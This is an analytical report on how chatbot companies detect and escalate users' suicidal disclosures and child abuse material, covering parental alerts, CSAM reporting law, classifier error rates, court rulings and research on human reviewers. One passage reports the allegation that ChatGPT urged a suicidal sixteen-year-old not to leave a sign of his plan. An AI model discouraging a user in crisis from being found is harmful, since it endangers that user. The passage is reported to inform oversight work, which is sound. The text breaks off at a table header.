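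The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of a single one. Four alerts are too few to establish this, and other explanations are possible. For example, reviewers may have noticed several new accounts following similar scripts and dismissed them as tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software missed the messages or a reviewer read them and decided against an alert.

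Two alerts in 450 prompts is also a less serious failure than it sounds. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource such as a helpline number, which is different from a message to a parent, and one alert could reasonably cover a whole evening's messages. The three-day delay is harder to excuse. The short tests could reveal missed alerts but not false ones, because every conversation in them contained an explicit disclosure.

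The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it takes some of its money from industry, including companies whose products it rates. It was not hostile to alerts. When OpenAI launched parental controls, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called them "a good starting point". A year later he warned that a teenager could discuss suicide for an hour without a parent hearing about it.

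### Adam Raine and the case for telling someone

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that its moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody ended the conversations or told his family. According to their complaint, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

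OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context. The company said its response to the court included "difficult facts" about the user's mental health and circumstances, and it submitted the transcripts under seal. OpenAI argued in that response that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of the company's terms.

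Both accounts could be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times without anyone else in the house learning that something is wrong. If the family's figures are right, the software had already identified Adam as at risk but had no way to alert a person who could act. OpenAI introduced its parental notices five months after he died.

It is much less certain that an alert would have saved him. He would have had to agree to link his account, a reviewer would have had to reach his case in time, and his parents would have had to find a way to help. But the argument for alerts doesn't require certainty, because a death that an alert might have prevented is worse than the awkward conversation a mistaken alert may cause.

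### Abusive relatives and users who go silent

An alert can endanger a teenager as well as embarrass them. One of the Institute's invented teenagers, fourteen-year-old Amara, has lost her mother and lives with an abusive father, who would presumably be her linked parent. One test message reads, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." The Institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure for all its characters, but an alert might have put Amara in more danger.

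OpenAI's published process does not explain what reviewers should do when the parent is part of the problem. Trusted Contact is only for adults, but in August 2025 the company was exploring whether teenagers could name their own emergency contact "with parental oversight". That would help Amara only if her father could not veto her choice.

Leaving the chat out of the alert gives limited protection against outing. Suppose a gay teenager is suicidal because he fears his parents' reaction. The alert would not mention his sexuality, but his parents would ask what was wrong, and some parents would demand to see his phone.

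Adults avoid much of this by choosing the recipient themselves. But they have to do so in advance, and the people at greatest risk may have nobody to name. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) notes that setup may be difficult for a person already in crisis.

Teenagers who know about the alerts may also stop confiding in ChatGPT, or avoid the alerts by using an account that isn't linked to a parent's or by registering as an adult. OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but the Institute's adult-registered accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13.

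How much this matters depends on how much users lose when they stop writing. Suppose that, of 1,000 suicidal teenagers who write to ChatGPT, its replies lead 50 to get help and alerts lead another 20 to get it. If the alerts made fewer than about 285 of the 1,000 stop writing, and those who stopped were typical of the group, the system would still help more people overall. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any harm the alerts cause. The better ChatGPT's replies are, the more teenagers lose by not writing. The Institute found that ChatGPT in its teenage mode missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the Institute's experts considered warranted.

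### Other chatbots and the state laws

Most other large chatbot companies rely on automatic responses, as Microsoft does with Copilot. Anthropic, which restricts its Claude app to adults, uses a classifier that shows a banner with helplines. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, instead barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Meta said in February 2026 that it was building alerts for parents whose teenagers try to discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI.

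Specialist services can alert parents faster. In the Institute's tests of AI mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and people use them to talk about their mental health, so reviewers have a shorter queue and fewer ambiguous messages.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include such referrals, and companies must publish it. Both laws define companion chatbots by their ability to sustain a human-like relationship with the user,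 and it is debatable how far that definition covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

Neither law requires companies to have a person read the conversation or to notify a parent, friend or the police. A company can comply by sending the user an automatic message, without using human reviewers. This spares users the intrusion of human review, but it would not have alerted Adam Raine's parents.

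New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California lets people who suffer harm sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count will not include alerts to relatives or show whether anyone who saw a helpline number called it.

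## Child sexual abuse reports and the role of human viewing

US federal law lets companies decide whether to report a threat of violence, but requires them to report child sexual abuse. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (18 U.S.C. 2258A), a company that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to police in the US and abroad. Since 2024, companies have also had to report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

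The duty to report begins only when a company knows about the material, and the same section does not require the company to search for it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but only about 300 made any in 2025, and five of those sent more than three-quarters of all reports. A company that reports nothing may have no offenders among its users or may not be searching for the material.

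Congress has a constitutional reason not to order searches. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If the law forced companies to scan users' files, courts might treat them as agents of the government and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. But leaving the choice to companies can harm victims. In July 2026 Apple defeated a proposed class action by people who alleged that images of their abuse had been stored on iCloud. The judge said the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act, according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*.

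### Known images and new ones

Companies that do search usually start by comparing the fingerprints, or hashes, of files with lists that people have built from known abuse images. NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share. That list held 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025 and went to 78 companies. Google also keeps its own list. At least one employee views each image before the company adds it, according to a Google declaration quoted by a U.S. District Court (2019) in California. So when a user's file matches, someone has looked at an earlier copy of the image, perhaps years before, but not necessarily at the user's file.

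An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures, and count two files as a match if their hashes are close enough. A loose threshold catches cropped and recoloured copies, but it also matches unrelated pictures.

Matching cannot find an image that nobody has catalogued, so some companies add a classifier that estimates whether a new image shows abuse. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* distinguishes classifiers trained on real abuse images from systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined systems spare developers from handling illegal material, but they can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. They would also tend to flag a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath because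 it shows both nudity and a child.

After a match or a high score, the company can either have a person check the file or report it automatically. NCMEC's analysts then label new files by content and the child's estimated age, and its software recognises the same files when they arrive again. This greatly reduces how much staff have to view, because only 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

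### OpenAI's rising figures

OpenAI publishes two totals for each half-year, the number of reports it sent to the CyberTipline and the number of pieces of content in them:

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose almost 80-fold in the first year and by 69% in the second. Abuse on ChatGPT is very unlikely to have grown 80-fold in a year. When WIRED covered the first increase in December 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson attributed it to new features that accepted image uploads, growth in users, and investment in the company's capacity to review and act on reports.

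The way OpenAI files its reports also seems to have changed. In early 2024 each report contained more than three pieces of content on average, but a year later the average was about one. If OpenAI had grouped content as it did in early 2024, it would have filed about 22,000 reports in early 2025 instead of 75,000. OpenAI also says that it may send several reports about the same user or image and that it counts follow-up reports on serious cases separately, so the totals do not show the number of offenders.

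User growth could account for all of the second increase. OpenAI counted about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in March 2025 and 900 million in early 2026. On those figures, it sent about 150 reports per million weekly users in the first half of 2025 and 141 in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because some reports concern OpenAI's other products.

Changes in what companies must report can raise the totals too. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of child sex trafficking by 323%, and NCMEC links both increases to the 2024 law that made such reports compulsory. Better tools can also raise the totals. The nonprofit ROOST, which makes free software for reviewing harmful content, warns in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that hotline figures reflect how much companies detect and report rather than how much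 abuse occurs. The number of different users OpenAI reported, and how many of them police found to have committed a crime, would be more informative than either of its totals.

### Amazon's million false alarms

The number of reports that companies linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models. NCMEC found that Amazon's reports contained no information about an offender or a victim that police could act on.

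In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces how the public misunderstood for months what Amazon had found. In July 2025 the New York Times, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The CyberTipline form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for images made by AI, written requests, uploads and files in training data. In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

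After people reviewed the files, Amazon found that only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 abuse reports to NCMEC were correct, a precision of 0.4%, and retracted the rest. The company had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches. This was sensible for cleaning training data, where little is lost by discarding a harmless picture, but it was a poor standard for reports to NCMEC, which has to find children in danger. NCMEC had received about 84 reports a day from Amazon's AI division in 2024 and was now receiving over 2,000.

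Amazon could have used the loose limit to discard files and still had a person check those files before reporting any. At ten seconds a file, checking all 1.1 million would have taken about 3,050 hours, less than two years' work for one person. Amazon already had people verify matches in customers' accounts at Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, where they reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in the same year. The unchecked reports at least implicated no customers, because the files came from the public web.

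Amazon and NCMEC disagree about what they told each other. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that Amazon would not have enough information to make the reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had chosen not to give details, had left out even the files and their hashes, and had disclosed the false positives only in January 2026. NCMEC criticised Amazon publicly even though, as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) notes, Amazon helps to fund it and has a seat on its board.

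Reports with too little information are a wider problem. To act on a report, police usually need details of the user, the image itself and a possible location. More than half of the 2025 reports from each of 12 companies named by NCMEC lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place. The 12 include four AI businesses: Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Invoke AI and Elon Musk's X.AI. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026 but did not mention any from the other two.

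Some reports about AI do concern offenders. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports, excluding those from Amazon, of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material.

### When police may open a file

Whether an employee has looked at a file also affects what police may do with it. Courts allow police to repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but police need one to search further. If a Google employee opens a user's image and reports it, an officer can open it too. The law is less clear when only software has examined the image.

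The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software matched four images attached to emails in Luke Wilson's account, and the company reported them without anyone opening them. NCMEC forwarded the images to a San Diego task force without opening them either. An officer there looked at them without a warrant, then described them in applications to search Wilson's account and home, according to Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2021).

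The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the officer had violated the Fourth Amendment. The officer learned new and important information by looking, and intruded further on Wilson's privacy than Google had. A Google employee had once viewed what was supposedly the same image, but that made no difference because that image belonged to someone else and the right to privacy is personal.

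Federal appeals courts have since divided on the question. The Second Circuit agreed with *Wilson* in 2024, and the Fourth Circuit did so in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026) reported. In the Fourth Circuit's case, a Google employee had viewed 31 of a user's files, but an investigator also opened three that nobody had viewed. The court reasoned that Google's software had only assigned those three a serial number, whereas the investigator saw their contents, according to DLG Learning Center's *Hash Hits, Human Eyes, and the Limits of Private Search*.

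The Fifth and Sixth Circuits take the opposite view, and the Eleventh Circuit sided with them in *United States v. Brillhart* in July 2026. The court treated the automated match itself as a private search. On this view, the officer who later opened the file learned nothing new that mattered, because the match had already established what the file was.

The Eleventh Circuit's argument is persuasive when a file is an exact copy of an image that trained people have checked. It is much weaker for loose matches, since opening Amazon's files would have shown an officer that 99.6% of them were not abuse material. It is weaker still when a classifier flags a new image, because nobody has viewed an earlier copy. As AI companies rely more on classifiers, whether their reviewers open files may therefore matter more in court.

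Two Wisconsin rulings show how confusing the result can be. In September 2025 a federal judge there ruled that investigators had acted unlawfully when they viewed a matched file that no employee had seen, and rejected good faith as an excuse, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). Four months later the state's supreme court let police keep a Snapchat video that no one at the company or NCMEC had viewed before a state justice department employee watched it, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

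A warrant requirement usually delays a case rather than defeating it. The Second Circuit noted that a match may well give police sufficient grounds for a warrant. Courts may also admit evidence that police obtained without a required warrant. The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction in its case, partly because the defendant had later consented to a search of his phone.

A *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in October for a man named Adam Blocker, asks the Supreme Court whether users who accept a company's terms of service allow the government to search their files without a warrant. If the Court held that they do, it would matter much less whether an employee had viewed the files first.

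Human viewing can help or harm the user. A reviewer who opens a flagged file may see that it is harmless and prevent a report. But if the reviewer wrongly confirms the flag, police can look at the file without a warrant.

### A father's photographs for the doctor

Human review did not help the father in the best-known mistaken report, which Google made in 2021. Kashmir Hill told his story in the New York Times in August 2022, in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*.

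In February 2021, Mark, a father in San Francisco whose surname Hill withheld, noticed that his small son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared up. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to his Google account.

Two days later Google closed the account. Mark lost his email, contacts and family photographs, and he lost his phone number because Google was his mobile provider. The flagged photographs were new, so Google had detected them with a classifier rather than by matching them to known images. According to Hill, a human moderator would then have reviewed them before Google made its report.

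Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account and gave no further reason. Meanwhile, the San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in it, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach Mark by phone or email because Google had cut off both. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore the account.

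Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs. It also pointed to a video, found in a later review, of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment. Police had searched the whole account and closed the case.

The first reviewer may have been careful and still made this mistake. A medical photograph can look almost the same as an abusive one. The difference in Mark's case was the reason for taking the photographs, and the evidence of it was in messages to the clinic that the reviewer presumably did not see. A second reviewer with the same photographs would probably have made the same decision.

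Google's refusal to reverse its decision is harder to defend. By the end, it had an explanation it could have checked with the clinic, and it had the conclusion of a detective who had seen far more than its reviewers. The reporting law requires a company to report apparent abuse material, but not to close the account or keep it closed. Google could have reported the photographs, suspended the account during the investigation and restored it once the police had cleared Mark.

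The law encourages companies to report when in doubt, because it penalises those that knowingly stay silent and largely protects reporting companies from lawsuits. Hill found a second father, in Houston. Google had reported him over medical photographs in the same month, and the police cleared him too. Two cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and other families may not want to talk about theirs.

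In November 2023 Hill described another case, in which a mother, Jennifer Watkins, lost her Google account because her seven-year-old son had uploaded a video of his bare bottom to YouTube. Google restored the account after the newspaper contacted the company. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required hosting companies to give users specific reasons when closing their accounts. US federal law still does not require a company to reconsider a ban when police clear the user.

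Parents may now run a similar risk with chatbots, for instance by uploading a photograph of a child's rash to ask what it is. How often that leads to a report depends on the classifier and on what reviewers know about the conversation. A ChatGPT reviewer who could read the parent's question alongside the photograph would have some of the context that Google's moderator seems to have lacked.

### OpenAI's new classifier

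On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced the release of a classifier for abuse images in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it on material from past cases. The tool scores how likely an image is to show abuse and separately signals if the image may be AI-generated. Other organisations can use it for free, but only if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

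OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of which showed abuse, the new one would flag 520, including roughly the same 100. The share of flagged images that showed abuse would rise from 10% to 19%, and reviewers would open 420 harmless images instead of 900.

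The main benefit is therefore to users' privacy, because reviewers open far fewer innocent pictures. They still see all the abusive images, which are the most likely to traumatise them. Hash-matching does more to reduce that exposure. Once someone has confirmed a new image and a company or NCMEC has added its hash to a list, software can recognise later copies without anyone viewing them.

Results from the classifier's first outside users are not directly comparable. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts AI image models, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. A company may confirm a violation without banning anyone, and fal's figure excludes lower-confidence flags. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common abuse images are on each service, so neither figure predicts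 how the tool will perform elsewhere.

OpenAI published the classifier's weaknesses when it released the tool. ROOST, which helped to launch the classifier and so is not a neutral judge, called this a first for this kind of tool. The classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also correctly flagged only 61.3% of abuse images whose subjects OpenAI's data labelled as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. If the same gap appears in real use, the classifier will miss abuse of Black children two and a half to four times as often as abuse of children in other groups. More careful reviewers could not correct that, because the missed images would never enter their queue.

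OpenAI also began warning ChatGPT users who try to find child sexual abuse material. The company removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the user to specialist help to stop offending. Repeated attempts may lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. A written request may contain no illegal image, so OpenAI can warn the user first. If a user uploads apparent abuse material and OpenAI knows about it, the company must report it, even the first time.

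## Experiments on attention, fatigue and agreement among reviewers

Google's moderator misjudged a father's photographs because the explanation was in messages the moderator presumably never saw. Reviewers who have the context can still make mistakes, because most of what they read may be harmless and software has already flagged it. No published experiment seems to have tested people on real flagged chatbot conversations. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as checking X-rays, screening luggage and rating online comments, and some of it applies to chat logs much better than the rest.

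### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to screen simulated luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and none of the radiologists reported noticing the additions. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed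 in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

Besides the number of cancers, the two readings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second one was a study. But people would normally take more care over patients who seem real, which makes it harder to attribute the higher miss rate in the clinic to that difference.

In a baggage-screening phone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

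In the earlier invented example of police referrals, about one flagged user in 1,100 (0.09%) was planning an attack, making such users as rare as the hardest items in the game. In the suicide example, 93% of the flags were correct, so rarity should cause few misses there. The same reviewer could therefore be reliable on suicide flags but unreliable on police referrals, and a company that tested its staff only on suicide cases would not discover the difference.

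Reading is a different task from looking at pictures, and there is less evidence about it. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment in which 33 students handled emails, 1%, 5% or 20% of which carried malicious attachments. The rarer the attacks were, the harder they were to spot. The sample is small, and an attachment is a more definite target than a violent intention.

OpenAI says signs of danger in a chat can be "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". Finding one alarming line among 300 messages is a search task, much like finding a gun in an X-rayed suitcase. The X-ray studies are a weaker guide to judgements about meaning, such as whether Daniel, the invented user who asked about night guards, is writing a crime story.

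### Failing to see or hesitating to report

A reviewer may miss a threat because it looks like the harmless items, or may notice it and decide that it is probably harmless. Psychologists distinguish these errors with two measures, both calculated from *H*, the share of targets that people report, and *F*, the share of harmless items that they wrongly report. The calculations use the function *z*, which converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

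d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling targets from harmless items, and a higher *c* means that they are more reluctant to report anything. Evans and colleagues' radiologists wrongly reported 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. On those figures, *c* was −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic, where it was rare. Their d′ was also lower in the clinic (1.4, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory), though the clinic figures pool 14 people and the laboratory figures only six.

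*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people far more reluctant to report a target but did not reliably change their ability to recognise one, so reluctance explains most of the increase in missed targets. Professionals showed a similar pattern to novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, so the true average effect is probably smaller than the published one. Most of the experiments also used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than attackers would appear in a queue of conversations flagged for violence.

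If the same holds for chats, telling reviewers how much doubt is enough to escalate a case would help more than teaching them to recognise threats.

The effect was stronger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that a harmless item was harmless, which encourages people to keep answering "no". A company that praised reviewers for each correct dismissal might be training them to miss the rare harmful conversation.

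Without feedback, the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that shaded gradually from one category into another. As one category became rare, people who got no feedback began to include borderline items they would previously have left out. Much of a chat reviewer's work is sorting of this kind, and reviewers usually don't learn what became of users whose flags they dismissed. They may therefore come to treat milder and milder jokes as threats, which would mean more false positives. The luggage and X-ray studies predict more false negatives. Only a test with chat logs could show which tendency is stronger.

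### Planting test cases

Airports already test their screeners on the job. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and tells screeners when they have caught it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, most of them containing a T, helped the students find more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain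 the benefit.

However, the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts mainly helped them find Ts. If a company planted only explicit threats like Darren Zhou's, with a named victim and a deadline, reviewers might get quicker at spotting those but no better at spotting an account like the one in Tumbler Ridge, where the user wrote violent scenarios for days. The planted chats would have to include vague cases, which are the hardest to write because experts may disagree about the right answer.

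Planted cases can also raise false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared them with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. Its two experiments, with 34 people each, used letters and then blurred discs that resembled tumours. One group of images had two readers, while the other had one reader who also saw enough planted targets to raise the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, the planted targets led to more hits and more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in d′. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but they also cite studies of cervical-cancer screeners and airport staff in which bursts of frequent targets did improve d′.

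A company could use planted chats either to measure reviewers' mistakes or to reduce them, and the two uses require very different numbers of chats. If it added 200 to the queue over a year and reviewers dismissed 40, their miss rate on such cases would be 20%, with a sampling range of about 15% to 26%. A random audit of real chats could hardly produce that figure, because it would include almost no attackers. The test would provide no information about threats the software never flagged.

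Reducing mistakes takes many more planted chats. For 5% of the queue to look like real plans, the company would have to add about 4,700 planted chats to the 90,000 flagged cases in the earlier example. At ten minutes each, they would add about 780 hours to the 15,000 that reviewers already spend. Matching Chen and Howe's 44% would take about 71,000 planted chats and nearly 12,000 more hours. The company would also need to stop every planted chat before it reached the police. Evans and colleagues used a similar safeguard, telling radiologists that a case was planted if they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

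### False alarms and machine advice

People who hear many false alarms tend to stop responding to them, which is called alert fatigue. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reports on a comparison of three systems that mark possible explosives on X-rays of cabin bags. Whether screeners acted on an alarm depended on how likely the bag was to contain explosives. If fewer than half of the marked bags contain explosives, CASRA advises giving screeners clear instructions about what to do.

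The violence queue in the earlier example is far below that level. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. It would be sensible to instruct reviewers to read the surrounding conversation before dismissing any flag, even when the last hundred were false.

Automation bias instead makes reviewers more likely to trust the flag. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested what happens when the machine is wrong. They asked 450 people to report posts that were illegal under German criminal law in a simulated social media feed, where two of the 12 posts were illegal. One group worked without help. A second saw a language model's single suggestion of which law a post broke, with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several laws, with no suggested answer.

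People who had help received correct advice about one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice about the other. When the advice was wrong, those who saw arguments for and against chose the correct law more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion led to faster decisions when it was right, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports and sometimes made those reasons worse.

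The participants were ordinary users who knew far less about law than a trained moderator knows about company policy, but their task of matching a text to one of several rules is close to what a first reviewer does. In Daniel's case, a review tool built on this idea would list the evidence for attack planning (the named grievance and the questions about security) and the evidence against it (the crime story and the absence of a weapon), instead of displaying "attack planning, 97%".

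*ComplLLM* (2026) describes the experiment closest to chat review, in which 232 people recruited online each judged 28 conversations between humans and chatbots as toxic or not toxic. The conversations came from a research dataset, and the majority view of its many raters counted as the correct answer. Participants always saw the verdict of one group of those raters. For some conversations they also saw the prediction of a strong computer model, and for others they saw a list of written cues that the group tended to overlook.

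Without help, participants were right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. They were right 48.2% of the time with the model's prediction and 60.9% with the written cues. The prediction contained the most useful information, so participants should have done better by copying it. They trusted the model too little, which shows that a bare score can fail when reviewers ignore it as well as when they believe it.

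The 11-point improvement is substantial, but 60.9% is still poor, and agreeing with the majority about toxicity differs from recognising a dangerous person. The cues also came from a system trained on the same kind of conversation. A company would need many past cases with known outcomes to build a similar system for threats, but companies rarely learn how these cases turn out.

Both experiments bear on the proposal to hide the machine's score until reviewers have recorded their own judgement. In *ComplLLM*, hiding the prediction would have made almost no difference. In the study by Sekwenz and colleagues, a wrong suggestion did more harm than balanced arguments. Neither tested the full proposal, in which reviewers see the score after a first judgement and may then change their minds. A company could test it cheaply by randomly hiding the score on some cases and comparing the decisions.

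### How often two reviewers agree

If two careful reviewers read the same chat and disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the standard is unclear. The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which they give the same answer. This share can be high by chance alone when violations are rare, as in the earlier example of two people marking chats at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

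κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared the labels of several language models with human labels on comments from news sites. For one model, Haiku, the published rates work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 comments:

| | People: toxic | People: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: toxic | 27 | 48 | 75 |
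| Model: not toxic | 48 | 877 | 925 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The model and the people agree on 27 + 877 = 904 comments, or 90.4%. By chance, they would both choose "toxic" for 0.075 × 0.075 of the comments and "not toxic" for 0.925 × 0.925, a total of 86.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.904 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or 0.31. The model found little more than a third of the comments that people considered toxic, which the 90.4% agreement doesn't show. If half the comments had been toxic, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.81.

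In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had rated more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in conversations about serious mental health problems. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI called this agreement "fair". Statisticians often use that word for a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, but OpenAI did not publish a kappa.

The missing kappa could range from moderate to very weak. Agreement of 71% to 77% means a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians considered half the responses undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they considered a fifth undesirable.

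The clinicians were also judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether the user was in danger. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, so the clinicians might agree more often on typical ones. But they had years of clinical training, which first reviewers may lack. OpenAI could easily give two reviewers the same flagged chats and publish how often both would alert a parent or escalate the case, which would be a more relevant measure of agreement.

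Reviewers' beliefs and politics account for some of their disagreement. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people of different races and political leanings rated the same 15 posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. In that study and a second one, more conservative raters tended to see more toxicity in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Someone reviewing AI conversations could likewise misread an unfamiliar dialect as threatening, and the user might lose an account over ordinary slang.

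Choosing reviewers from the group concerned changes the ratings, but the direction varies by group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content aimed at Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content aimed at Asian people as less toxic. A team of similar reviewers could therefore have an excellent kappa while all misjudging the same content.

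### Second readers, breaks and slower work

The value of having two people read each case depends on whether they make different mistakes. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which 22 people saw each display twice without being told which targets they had missed. When a display held two bright targets, they made an error on both viewings 4.8% of the time, about what would be expected by chance. When one of the targets was faint, they did so 17.8% of the time. A second look catches lapses of attention but is much less useful for targets that are hard to recognise.

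Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

The rule for combining two judgements matters too. In the earlier example, one reviewer recognised 80% of the 81 flagged planners and wrongly passed on 1% of 90,000 harmless users. The table adds a second reviewer who is equally good:

| Rule | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Precision |
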